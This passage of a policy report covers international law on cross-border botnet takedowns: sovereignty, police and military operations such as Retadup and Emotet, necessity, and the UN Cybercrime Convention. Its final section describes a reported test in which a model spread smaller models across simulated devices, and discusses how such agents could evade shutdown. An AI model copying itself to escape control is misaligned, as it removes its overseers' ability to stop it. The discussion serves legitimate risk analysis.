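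Governments are divided too. In 2019 France's armed forces ministry said that another state's intrusion into French systems can itself breach French sovereignty. In 2024 the African Union went further and called any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state unlawful. Germany claims the right to regulate computers on its territory and enforce its law over them, but does not regard negligible effects alone as a breach. Since 2018 Britain has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule that such intrusions could breach. On that view, an intrusion that falls short of prohibited intervention (roughly, coercing a state in its own affairs) may be unfriendly but is lawful. Chatham House contrasts this view with the Tallinn Manual's. The Hoover Institution's *"Defend Forward" and Sovereignty* also argues that the manual's commentary on Rule 4 claims too much.

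This dispute matters more to spies and soldiers than to police. Each state reserves law enforcement on its own territory for itself, so a foreign police operation there can be a breach even if it does no harm. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* lists law enforcement on another state's territory, alongside trespass by aircraft, among the acts that states and tribunals have called violations of sovereignty. A detective who deletes a password stealer from a computer abroad may therefore be on weaker legal ground than a spy who reads the owner's files.

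The rule could change if enough states hack foreign machines in criminal cases and the others accept the practice. *Tallinn, Hacking, and Customary International Law* treats police hacking as one area where states are already working out the rule in practice. But a government that never learned of an operation has not accepted it, so a lack of protest is fairly weak evidence of a new rule.

### Warrants for machines in unknown places

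Until 2016, American judges could normally authorise searches only in their own district. That year, a change to Rule 41 of the federal criminal procedure rules let them authorise remote searches outside it if someone has used technology to conceal where the computer is, or if the investigation involves damaged computers in five or more US districts, as botnet investigations usually do.

A warrant to search a machine whose location is unknown can easily take the FBI abroad, because the judge cannot rule out that the machine is in another country. *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020) quotes a commentator who feared "the largest expansion of extraterritorial enforcement jurisdiction in FBI history". The warrant makes the search lawful in the United States, but it does not replace the consent of the country where the machine turns out to be. Police who did not know the location have some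 excuse for acting without that consent. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, an exercise from a NATO-accredited research centre, the police lack that excuse because they know that the computers are in a state that rejects their legal requests and might destroy the evidence, and they break in anyway.

The FBI has relied on the second situation to change machines as well as search them. In April 2021 it deleted software that HAFNIUM, a hacking group with alleged links to the Chinese state, had left on American email servers. Rosenberg thinks this stretched the rule to its limits, because its text refers to searching, seizing and copying data but not to deleting it. The PlugX warrants were based on the same rule.

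A more recent case is Operation Masquerade, which the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* announced in April 2026. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings of home and office routers so that some users who tried to visit a real website reached a fake one. The FBI sent commands to routers in the United States that collected evidence, removed the Russian settings and blocked the method used to break in. Officials first tested the commands on the affected models, and owners could undo the changes by resetting the router. The owners had no prior warning, according to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*, though the FBI arranged for internet providers to tell them afterwards.

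Russian intelligence had hijacked routers in many countries, but the FBI sent commands only to those in the United States. The FBI therefore needed no foreign consent, but it did not change the foreign routers. In an earlier operation, it disrupted Russian control over thousands of infected machines worldwide by removing malicious software called Cyclops Blink from the few devices that controlled the botnet. Owners still had to secure their own devices, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*.

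The Netherlands has a broader hacking law, in force since March 2019. With a judge's authorisation, Dutch police can break into a suspect's computer in serious cases, copy data and make it inaccessible. They may go ahead if they cannot reasonably find out where the computer is, but once they learn that it is abroad, they are supposed to ask the host state for help. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives police little reason to look hard for the location. It would also work poorly against software that moves between countries every few hours, which could be somewhere else by the time the host state answered.

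Dutch police had changed what happened on foreign machines before this law existed. In 2010 they seized the servers behind the Bredolab botnet and used them to show a warning to owners of infected computers around the world. They had no general consent from the countries where those owners lived, and there is no public record of a protest. The obvious danger was that criminals would copy the idea, since unexpected messages claiming to be from the police are a common scam.

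### Retadup: one prosecutor and more than a hundred countries

In 2019 French police went much further than a warning. Retadup was a worm that used infected Windows computers to mine cryptocurrency and installed other malware on them. Researchers at Avast, a Czech antivirus company, found a design flaw that would let anyone who controlled the worm's command server disable the infections. The operators moved that server from country to country, but in early 2019 it was in the Paris region.

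Avast took its findings on the Retadup worm to the French Gendarmerie's cybercrime unit at the end of March. The unit presented the plan to a prosecutor, who approved it in July, according to Tripwire's *Joint Effort Neutralized Over 850K Infections of Retadup Worm*. Meanwhile, the gendarmes copied the worm's server without interrupting it and saw that infected computers contacted it every 30 seconds. They then replaced it with their own server, which answered requests for instructions with an empty file presented as an update. This made the worm inactive. The FBI helped with the domain names and servers in the United States.

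The French server had neutralised about 850,000 infections after 45 days, according to cur.at's *Avast and French police take over malware botnet and disinfect 850,000 computers*. InCyber's *A release of digital hostages* puts the total at 1,261,000 by late September. The number presumably rose as people switched on computers that had been off during the summer. The infections were in over 100 countries, according to Silicon UK's *French Cyber Police Takedown Paris-based Botnet*. Peru had nearly 35% of them, or roughly 300,000 of the first 850,000.

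France had its own prosecutor's approval and American cooperation, but it did not seek the consent of Peru or the other affected countries. None of them complained. The InCyber article defends this choice, but its author was not neutral, as he is a retired general who ran the Gendarmerie officers' research centre. He points out that the infected computers always made the first contact, so the gendarmes only answered. He also argues that France acted in good faith and could have claimed self-defence, because the botnet might have attacked French interests. The self-defence claim is weak because international law requires an armed attack, and a botnet that was mostly mining cryptocurrency was far from one.

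Participants disagree about what happened to the computers. Avast says that the worm destroyed itself. A gendarme who led the work told Futura, in *FIC 2020 : la cybergendarmerie fait l'autopsie de l'anéantissement d'un réseau de botnets* (2020), that his team had not disinfected anything. The prosecutor's office had warned that neutralising the botnet with a script would be illegal, so the gendarmes sent an empty file, and the inactive worm stayed on the disk. The distinction may have mattered in French law, but it means little for an owner in Lima, because foreign police had still deliberately changed how a program on that person's computer behaved.

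The empty file was much less likely to crash a computer than a removal script. But if it had been faulty, nearly every machine that was switched on would have fetched it within a minute. The gendarmes did not warn individual owners, partly because fraudsters often imitate police messages. So some owners never learned that other malware might remain.

Five years later French prosecutors took part in the PlugX clean-up, in which each state decided for itself whether to take part. Infected machines made the first contact there too, so police could equally have argued that they were only answering. The decision to ask states first suggests that this argument had not convinced everyone. Asking also limited the campaign, which reached far fewer machines than the action against Retadup.

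### Court orders won by companies

A company can sue, although it cannot search a house or make an arrest. In the United States, Microsoft usually brings a case against unnamed operators, shows the judge that they are abusing its software or trademarks, and asks for an order before the operators learn of the case. The order binds American registries and hosting firms, so infected computers abroad lose the domain names or servers they were using. This requires no foreign government's agreement and no change to a foreign machine. Where the servers are abroad, Microsoft depends on foreign hosting firms and network operators to help.

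Microsoft used this method against TrickBot in October 2020. Within about a week, it said it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, but Cyware reported that TrickBot was active again by the following March. No foreign state is on record as protesting, which is unsurprising because the formal order applied only to companies in the United States.

These orders can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In 2014 a judge let Microsoft take control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service gives home computers a stable internet name. Criminals used some of the names, but millions belonged to legitimate users, and many of those stopped working. No-IP had no chance to respond in court beforehand. When a judge hears only one side, the judge has to rely on that side's description of how the system works and who depends on it.

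Governments use domain seizures in the same way. The US Justice Department did not need China's consent when it seized domains in August 2026 to cut off QScan and QTRouter, two hacking platforms used by a Chinese state-sponsored group. GovTech Review's *US DoJ and FBI seize Chinese hacking platforms* (2026) reports the seizure.

### Military operations

The US military attacked TrickBot at about the same time as Microsoft's case. On 22 September 2020, and again on 1 October, infected computers received a configuration file that listed each machine's own address as the control server's. Any computer that used the file then tried to get its commands from itself. US officials told the press that Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, was responsible and wanted to protect the coming presidential election from ransomware.

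The infected computers were in many countries. No public record shows that Cyber Command asked those countries first, or that any of them protested. The gang recovered, and French prosecutors still listed TrickBot among the targets of Operation Endgame in May 2024, according to the Tribunal de Paris's *Opération cyber internationale Endgame* (2024).

In late October 2020, US agencies warned that criminals who used TrickBot were about to launch a wave of ransomware attacks on American hospitals. The timing makes retaliation plausible, but the gang had attacked hospitals before and may have planned these attacks anyway.

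Military planners sometimes consider the host country. In 2016, before Cyber Command deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers abroad, American officials argued over whether to tell the host governments. Ichida (2026) notes that Britain and the United States have since disclosed offensive operations abroad against states or groups of hackers.

Japan has now written such operations into law. From 1 October 2026, a date set by the cabinet, police and the Self-Defense Forces may delete harmful programs from a suspected attacker's server when they detect signs of a serious attack, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). The law covers servers in other countries, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* warns of possible international repercussions. Because the law is public,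 other states have more notice of what to expect than they had with TrickBot.

### The Emotet file as a test

The removal file that German police sent to Emotet's victims is a good test of these rules, because the police were fairly careful and the owners almost certainly benefited. As Hasherezade and Segura report, an FBI affidavit stresses that foreign police, not FBI agents, replaced the malware on servers in their own jurisdiction. It also says that the FBI sought a warrant "out of an abundance of caution". American officials evidently knew about the plan, and the other partners in the takedown presumably did too. There is no sign that police asked the dozens of other countries with infected machines, or that any of them protested.

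The operation's legality was doubtful even under German law. The head of Germany's federal police admitted that his agency had no legal basis for a complete clean-up, and the agency described the measure as preserving evidence, according to Rosenberg. Europol told TechTarget that it had not been involved in the April removal. A 2026 bill published by the Bundestag would give the federal police clear powers to repel cyberattacks. In a paper, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asks that more of those powers require a judge's approval, including the power to redirect or block traffic (Bundestag). Such a law could settle the question within Germany, but it could not give consent on behalf of another country.

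The file would probably fall below Germany's own threshold for a breach of sovereignty, since it disabled a criminal program and did no known damage, but it would be a breach under the African Union's position. The amount of damage hardly matters under the older rule on policing, because police altered computers abroad as part of a criminal case.

The file that police used on machines infected with Emotet was probably a breach in countries that had not agreed to it, although no government had much reason to complain. The best defence is that police only placed the file on servers at home, and the infected machines fetched it. But Emotet's operators had delivered their own updates in the same way, and nobody would deny that they had interfered with their victims' computers. An operation that broke hospital computers would have been a much harder test of the law.

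### The plea of necessity

A state that breaks a rule in an emergency may have an excuse. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), which courts largely treat as a statement of existing law, allows a plea of necessity only if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. A state loses the plea if it contributed to the emergency.

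The usual example is the Torrey Canyon oil spill of 1967. The tanker, which sailed under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other attempts to limit the damage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

Necessity suits a spreading program better than the other legal excuses do. Unlike countermeasures, which a state can take only against another state that has broken international law, necessity does not require the host state to have done anything wrong. It also does not require anyone to identify an attacker, so it could cover an agent without an operator. Germany accepts that necessity can apply to cyber operations in narrow circumstances, and the expert panel that prepared Japan's law named it as a possible justification for acting on foreign servers.

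Suppose a program is disabling hospital computers in state A and the number of copies doubles every day, so that a thousand copies would become a million in ten days. Many of the copies are in state C, which does not answer A's calls. The peril is clearly grave, and it is also imminent because hospitals are already failing.

The plea of necessity is much harder to make before anyone has been hurt. In 1997, ruling on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to happen, but it found Hungary's fears too uncertain. A government worried about a program that had only copied itself quietly could fail for the same reason, even though there would be fewest copies to remove at that stage.

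The "only way" condition is also demanding. A state cannot rely on necessity if it has another lawful option, even an expensive or inconvenient one. A would have to show that it could not protect the hospitals by blocking traffic from C, fixing the weakness in their computers or persuading the hosting companies to act. It should also have asked C, with a deadline that matched the speed of the threat. The operation must also be effective. If copies in D would reinfect C's machines by the next morning, deleting those in C might protect nobody, so A would also need a plan for D or some use for the time it gained.

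A must also consider C's interests. Removing a program from home routers would rarely harm anything essential to C, but switching off a server that runs its power grid could. If the copies are in forty states, A must make this judgment for each state.

The final condition could be a problem for a country where companies develop powerful AI. A state is not automatically at fault for a company's accident, but if A's officials had been warned that the company's safeguards were inadequate and had done nothing, C could argue that A had contributed to the emergency. Even if A's plea succeeded, it would apply only while the peril lasted, and A might still owe compensation for damage.

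### Mistakes, retaliation and imitation

No country has publicly justified any of the operations above by necessity, so the limits of necessity in this field are largely untested. The practical objections, such as the risk that investigators act on the wrong machine, are at least as serious as the legal ones. A can plead necessity without proving who launched an attack, but it still has to know which machines are dangerous and what else they do, because a hijacked server may also hold a clinic's records.

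Testing reduces the danger, but it takes time. The FBI could test its commands on particular router models, and more than three months passed between Avast's approach to the gendarmes and the action against Retadup. A state facing a program that doubles daily would have to act with much less preparation, so mistakes are most likely in the cases where the claim of necessity is strongest. A removal command that restarts a computer is harmless in most homes but could be dangerous in an operating theatre or a chemical plant.

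C would also have trouble telling a clean-up from an attack. Its officials would see a foreign government enter and alter computers on C's territory, and they could not easily check whether it had left anything behind. If A's military carried out the operation, or if the two states were already hostile, C might respond before working out what A had done. Telling C in advance would help, unless C's officials were protecting the people behind the program.

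Rosenberg calls the precedent set by the Emotet and HAFNIUM operations "easily abused". If Germany may remove a program from computers abroad because it considers the program malicious, another government could claim the same right to remove software that helps people get around censorship. The conditions of Article 25 offer some protection, because such software is hardly a grave peril, but each government would be the first to judge whether its own case met them.

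Wilde and Landi (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, still see the growth of police cyber operations as broadly positive. Their case is reasonable for operations like Retadup, where the intrusion was slight and victims had little chance of removing the worm themselves. Rosenberg would require police to use the least intrusive method that works and would give affected individuals somewhere to complain. The Carnegie Endowment suggests standard criteria for consent, so states can agree to operations more easily. Under such an arrangement, France could have had Peru's permission before it found the server, but a state that refuses all cooperation would be unlikely to join.

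## The UN Cybercrime Convention: wider membership and its limits

China, India and Russia have never joined the Budapest Convention, so investigators elsewhere cannot rely on it when a server or suspect is in one of those countries. All three have signed the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. By early December 2026, only three states had ratified it, and it was not yet in force. Even after it takes effect, governments will be able to refuse to cooperate almost as freely as they can under the Budapest Convention.

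### A Russian proposal, much reduced

Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russian officials concluded that one of the convention's articles infringed their country's sovereignty. Alexander Seger, a former Council of Europe official who worked on the convention, says they misread it. Russia then wrote its own treaty. It presented a draft in July 2016 at a forum held under the auspices of the FSB, its security service, and took a public version to the UN in October 2017.

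In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a treaty, as Gazeta's *ONU aprova decisão para criação de tratado para combater o cibercrime* reports. The United States and the EU objected that UN experts were still considering whether the world needed one. Negotiations ran from 2022 to 2024, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*, and the treaty's opponents took part. Russia had wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the final text mostly concerns hacking, fraud and sexual abuse. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, and 71 states and the EU signed it in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025, according to the United Nations.

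### What the treaty adds

Suppose country C, which held the third server in the invented router case, joins the UN treaty but not the Budapest Convention. Under the text in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), investigators in A could call a contact point in C at any hour (Article 41). They could ask C to have the server's data preserved (Article 42) and then to search the server or seize the data (Article 44). C would have to give reasons if it refused.

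These articles follow the Budapest ones closely, and so do the five hacking crimes in Articles 7 to 11. Each crime still requires a person who acts intentionally, so the treaty has the same gap for an agent that nobody meant to release. The two treaties do differ on some points that matter in a takedown:

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of crimes outside the treaty | Any crime | Crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
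| Collecting traffic data in real time | Parties must help | Parties must "endeavour" to help |
| Reaching data abroad without asking the host state | Allowed for public data, or with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it | No provision |
| Deadlines | None | None, but a state must take account of a deadline that the other suggests |
| Confiscating equipment used in a crime | No provision | Parties must have the power |
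| Disputes | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if both states agree | Arbitration or the Court, unless a state has opted out |

The four-year threshold could matter for AI agents. If states made it a crime to release such an agent through negligence, the Budapest duty to cooperate would apply whatever the sentence. Under the UN treaty, C would owe A only electronic evidence, and only if the new crime carried a maximum sentence of at least four years. C could refuse even that if its own law had no such crime.

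The Budapest Convention makes a company liable only if a person committed the crime for its benefit. Article 18 of the UN treaty leaves out that condition and lets each state choose criminal, civil or administrative penalties. A state could find it easier to fine a developer company under the UN treaty, but the company must still have taken part in one of the treaty's crimes.

Article 41 also lets contact points help provide data "to avert an emergency", which the treaty defines as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. This provision, like the emergency rules in the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, probably would not cover an agent that was only copying itself.

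Under Article 48, states are to consider agreements for setting up joint investigation teams, and can otherwise agree case by case. A and C would still have to negotiate the kind of team that Eurojust sets up routinely for EU members.

The treaty provides no legal basis for remote operations like those against Retadup or Emotet. Under Article 5, nothing in the treaty entitles a state to do in another country what that country's law reserves for its own authorities. This protects C from A's police, but it also means A needs C's consent for any step on C's territory.

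### No duty to stop a running system

No article requires a state to disable a malicious system at another state's request. Article 28 requires each party to give its police the power to remove data from a computer or make it inaccessible, and the treaty's definition of data includes programs. C's police must therefore be able to delete an agent's code from a server in C. But C could still hand over a copy and leave the server running, as under the Budapest Convention.

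The confiscation rules give A a better argument. Article 31 requires parties to be able to seize, and later confiscate, equipment used in one of the treaty's crimes. Article 40 lets one state request seizures from another, and Article 50 covers requests for confiscation. A could ask C to seize the machine itself as an instrument of the crime, which would stop it from sending instructions.

This argument works best for a server that the criminals own. If they rented it, the hosting company may have acted in good faith, and Article 31 protects its rights. The argument also helps little with thousands of hacked home routers, and it fails if nobody has committed a crime.

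Article 34 requires each state to take effective steps, as far as its law allows, to ensure that people comply with requests to remove child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Because the negotiators wrote a removal duty for this content but no similar rule for malicious software, it is hard to argue that one is implied.

Article 40 also lets C refuse on most of the grounds in the Budapest Convention, including a lack of dual criminality, harm to its essential interests and limits on what its police could do in a domestic case. C must consult A before refusing on most of these grounds, but C makes the decision.

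### Ninety-six signatures and three ratifications

The convention had 96 signatories and three ratifications as of 4 December 2026, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). Qatar ratified in February 2026, and Azerbaijan and Viet Nam followed in April. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. A signature shows that a government may join later, but it does not oblige the government to answer cooperation requests.

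The official records fit Propp's count. A July copy of the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* lists 79 signatories, including the EU. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, records 16 more by 25 September, including India and Indonesia, for a total of 95. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) still gave 95 in early November, so the remaining signature in Propp's count probably came after that.

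The United States is not among them. The State Department told The Record at the time of the Hanoi ceremony that it "continues to review the treaty". American courts and companies control much of what investigators need, including the .com registry, so the UN convention would not give a state outside the Budapest Convention a new way to seek their help until the US joined.

The UN convention against organised crime, which also needed 40 ratifications, took effect less than three years after it opened for signature in December 2000. At the same pace, the cybercrime treaty would take effect by the second half of 2028. This is only a rough guide, but the cybercrime treaty had three ratifications in its first 13 months, which is no sign of a faster pace.

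The signatories include states where investigations have stalled. The main suspects in the Emotet, LockBit and Sality cases were probably in Russia, and US prosecutors link PlugX to the Chinese government. Russia and China have signed, as have Belarus, Iran and North Korea. But in these cases police mostly got the servers they needed without Russian help, and they lacked the suspects. The treaty would not change that, because it lets a state refuse to extradite its own citizens if it refers the case to its own prosecutors.

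Some states that carry out takedowns were not among the convention's 95 recorded signatories by late September 2026. They include all four states that acted against Sality that August (Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and the United States) and Ukraine, whose police raided Emotet's suspected operators. These states can use the Budapest Convention with one another, but they would have to join the UN treaty to use it to send a request to China or Russia.

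The first three ratifications also came with conditions. All three states opted out of compulsory arbitration and the International Court of Justice, so A could not take any of them to court over a refusal. Azerbaijan treats interference with data as a crime only if it causes serious harm, which could exclude an unnoticed infection of home routers. Viet Nam declared that it would apply the treaty on the basis of cooperation agreements with other states and the principle of reciprocity, so it may do little for a state with which it has no other agreement. Russia also planned to attach reservations when its government sent the treaty to parliament. Meduza reported in August that this would happen by the end of 2026.

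### A channel to more states, or help for repressive ones

The best argument for the UN treaty is that any state can join without an invitation. The Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* does not list Saudi Arabia or Viet Nam as parties, and lists Kazakhstan and Malaysia only among the states that have signed or been invited to join. All four have signed the UN treaty.

Without a treaty, A may not know whom to call in such a country, and an official there may have no legal power to help. A contact point and a preservation order would help even if the formal request still took the "months or years" that The Jakarta Post describes under older arrangements.

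Help with training gives poorer states a further reason to join. *Sixty-Five Nations Sign First UN Treaty To Fight Cybercrime* (Mishra, 2025) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, promised in Hanoi that no country would be "left defenceless", whatever its level of development. La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito* describes a chapter on helping developing countries train police, prosecutors and judges. UNODC, the UN's crime office, already runs such training. A willing government can do little in a takedown if it has nobody who can copy a server, so this help may do more for cooperation than some of the legal duties.

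The main objection is to the evidence that states must share. FIRE, an American free speech group, argues in *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills* that the four-year threshold lets governments choose which crimes count as serious. Many of them already punish criticism with long prison terms, and others could raise a penalty to bring an offence within the treaty. FIRE's example is a 2026 Malaysian bill with prison terms of up to seven years for some manipulated content, which critics fear could include satire. A requesting state may also ask for secrecy, so a dissident might never learn that another government had handed over their messages.

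Supporters reply that the treaty has safeguards. Under Article 6, nothing in it permits suppressing human rights, including freedom of expression. Article 24 requires investigative powers to be proportionate, and C need not help if it has good reason to think that A is pursuing someone for their political opinions. The European Commission's proposal that the EU sign the treaty, available on EU Monitor, describes it as compatible with the Budapest Convention and with the UN conventions on organised crime and corruption.

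The UN convention sets a stricter threshold for sharing electronic evidence than the Budapest Convention, which covers evidence of any crime. It still carries more risk because of which governments can send and answer requests. A British court can protect a dissident from a request by Iran, but the safeguards do little when both governments want the same person silenced. Judicial review, for example, is required only "as appropriate" and follows each state's own law. Two such governments could already help each other without a treaty, but the treaty makes their cooperation more routine and harder to criticise. That is a real harm, though nobody can yet say how large.

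The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of companies that includes Microsoft and Meta, called the convention a "surveillance treaty" and said it could make criminals of security researchers who test systems for weaknesses. UNODC answered that the treaty protects human rights and promotes legitimate research, according to TRT World's *UN cybercrime treaty to be signed in Vietnam*.

The text only partly supports that answer. Article 11 protects people who make or own hacking tools for authorised testing. Article 7, on illegal access, has no such exception and lets each state decide whether to require a dishonest motive. A researcher who maps a botnet by entering a criminal's server without permission could therefore be breaking C's law, even if C's police later use the results. The Budapest Convention leaves researchers in much the same position. But takedowns depend heavily on these researchers,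 who may take fewer risks if more governments can ask for evidence against them.

### The supplementary protocol

Although the treaty has yet to take effect, states are already discussing an addition to it. When the General Assembly adopted the treaty, it left the negotiating committee with a mandate to draft a protocol on matters that include further crimes. Grigory Lukyantsev of the Russian foreign ministry says that negotiations will begin in Vienna in January 2027, according to РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026). Propp more cautiously describes a meeting to consider negotiating a protocol. The treaty has three parties, and Article 62 requires 60 before their conference can consider adopting one.

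*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the proposals. China wants to add crimes such as online gambling and intentionally spreading false information with AI. It would also allow companies to be held liable for providing advertising, technical support or payment services if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using them. Russia's longer list includes extremism, public disorder, offences over historical content, the criminal use of AI, and a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computers. Russia also wants more powers for electronic surveillance and undercover work online.

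Several Western governments have urged restraint. The EU wants evidence of a gap first, and would limit any new crimes to clearly defined conduct specific to computers. Norway opposes new crimes where technology does not materially change the conduct or its effects. The UK would ask whether both the treaty and other international law fall short, and New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new duties. Anjum and Abdalla largely agree. They point out that the treaty's crimes apply whatever technology a person uses, so they already cover AI-assisted break-ins.

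None of these proposals would require a state to stop an autonomous system. China and Russia treat AI as something people use to commit crimes. Russia's catch-all provision covers only intentional acts, so it would not apply to an agent that escaped by accident. China's rule for service providers comes closest, because "should have known" is a lower standard than intent. It might apply to a company that kept an agent's servers running after a clear warning, but only if the company's service supported criminal activity. A rule this broad would also encourage companies to cut off anyone a government complained about.

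A narrow rule about agents without an operator could probably pass the tests that Britain and Norway propose, because existing treaties apply only when there is a crime. The mandate also allows such a rule, since it is not limited to new crimes. It would be harder to define the systems that a state must stop, because some governments would want to include software that helps people avoid censorship.

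### Does membership bring cooperation?

Many states that might use the new treaty already belong to older ones. The United States and Russia are both parties to the UN convention against organised crime, which uses the same four-year threshold as the new treaty, and they have a bilateral treaty on mutual legal assistance. LockBit was plainly an organised criminal group, but American prosecutors could not get custody of its alleged leader after they indicted him in 2024. The convention let Russia refuse to extradite a citizen, but Russia would then have had to put the case before its own prosecutors if the US asked. There is no public record of such a request, so the case is not clear evidence that Russia breached the convention. The Americans may have thought that asking was pointless.

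Russia has cooperated when it chose to. In January 2022 the FSB detained suspected members of REvil, another ransomware gang, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. By April, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Russian security official said that Washington had closed the two governments' cybersecurity channel. The same treaties were in force in both months, so political relations must explain most of the change.

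Friendly states also refuse each other's requests. Britain and the United States are both in the Budapest Convention, but in 2012 the British home secretary blocked the extradition of Gary McKinnon, whom the US accused of hacking military computers, because of the risk that he would kill himself. In 2018 an English court stopped the extradition of another accused hacker, Lauri Love, partly because of his health. Neither refusal did lasting damage, and British and American investigators later worked together against LockBit. One refusal is therefore weak evidence of how well two states cooperate overall.

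Silence and delay are more common problems than open refusal. The 2014 assessment that found waits of 6 to 24 months covered parties to the Budapest Convention, which had all promised to help one another. Ten states carried out the PlugX removal that Sekoia offered, when the Budapest Convention had more than 70 parties. Sekoia is a company and its offer was not a treaty request, so states that ignored it broke no treaty commitment. But if membership made states ready to act on infected machines, more of them should have taken part.

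China, by contrast, blocked Conficker's domain names in 2009 although it was outside the Budapest Convention, but that was a small request.

These cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and even a larger number would be hard to interpret. States that join a treaty tend to be those that already wanted to cooperate, so members would probably help more often than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Membership probably helps most where a government is willing to cooperate but lacks the legal basis, contact point or trained staff to do so. The UN treaty could make a real difference there once those countries ratify it. It would do much less in a state that protects the suspect or distrusts the country requesting help.

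Such a state might be more willing to help against an agent without an operator than against a ransomware gang, because it would have no citizen to protect and the agent may threaten the state's own computers too. China was in roughly this position with Conficker. But a hostile government might suspect that a request for help was a cover for spying, or prefer to keep the agent running and study it.

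## AI agents that spread without an operator: the evidence, and which takedown tools apply

How much help investigators would need from a hostile government depends on what the agent runs on. If every copy uses a model on one company's servers, that company can stop them all without help from abroad, but no company can do so if each copy carries its own model and runs on household devices. Researchers have built parts of this second kind of agent in tests. Several organisations have also found their own agents attacking outsiders, though in each case someone could still stop the system.

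### Fifteen TV boxes and a closed test network

On 12 October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that small AI models might be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. To run a model, a computer needs some supporting software and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights for anyone to use. Malicious software could therefore carry a model's weights with it or download them again on each new machine (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*).

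The researchers tested whether a small model could get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters (a measure of its size) succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, from small developer boards to Mac computers, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. Earlier botnets also infected many kinds of device, but a person had to adapt the malware to each new type of chip.

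They also bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model worked, but the boxes together produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token answer would take more than 20 minutes.

To test spreading, the researchers built a closed network of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without help from GLM-5.2.

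Because the researchers left the simulated devices without password protection, they describe the result as an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device instead of copying itself, because at 744 billion parameters it was far too large to run on them. The smaller model probably could not have continued spreading on its own.

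Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if models of that size keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate. It relies on an index of general ability, which may not track how well a model can spread across a network.

### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the setup to succeed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register.

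Kurtzer is right about self-replication under a strict definition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) limits the term to agents that deploy a complete working copy of themselves, including their weights, without human supervision. He is also mostly right about hacking, because the devices had no password. His claim about agency is less convincing, because GLM-5.2 found each device, set up the software and repeated the process without a person directing each step.

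Anthropic stated most of these limits itself, but its opening warning is much bolder than its results. The company filed to sell shares to the public soon afterwards, so it may have had a financial motive for the warning. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models for AI developers, told Engadget he thought a more likely motive was AI companies' worry about one another's recklessness. Either motive is possible, but the critics mainly dispute Anthropic's conclusions, and few seem to doubt its measurements.

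Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, thinks a real AI botnet would install a small coordination program on most devices, which would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. That would give investigators something to look for beyond the individual devices. In Anthropic's test, switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread. Anthropic's warning that there would be no central point to shut off applies to a replicator whose small model can do the whole job, which the company has not demonstrated.

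Slow spread is another weakness. Anthropic estimated from the performance of the TV boxes that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new device, and the 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours. A conventional worm can infect tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes. Moving files of several gigabytes and running one model across many homes would also create heavy traffic that network operators could easily notice.

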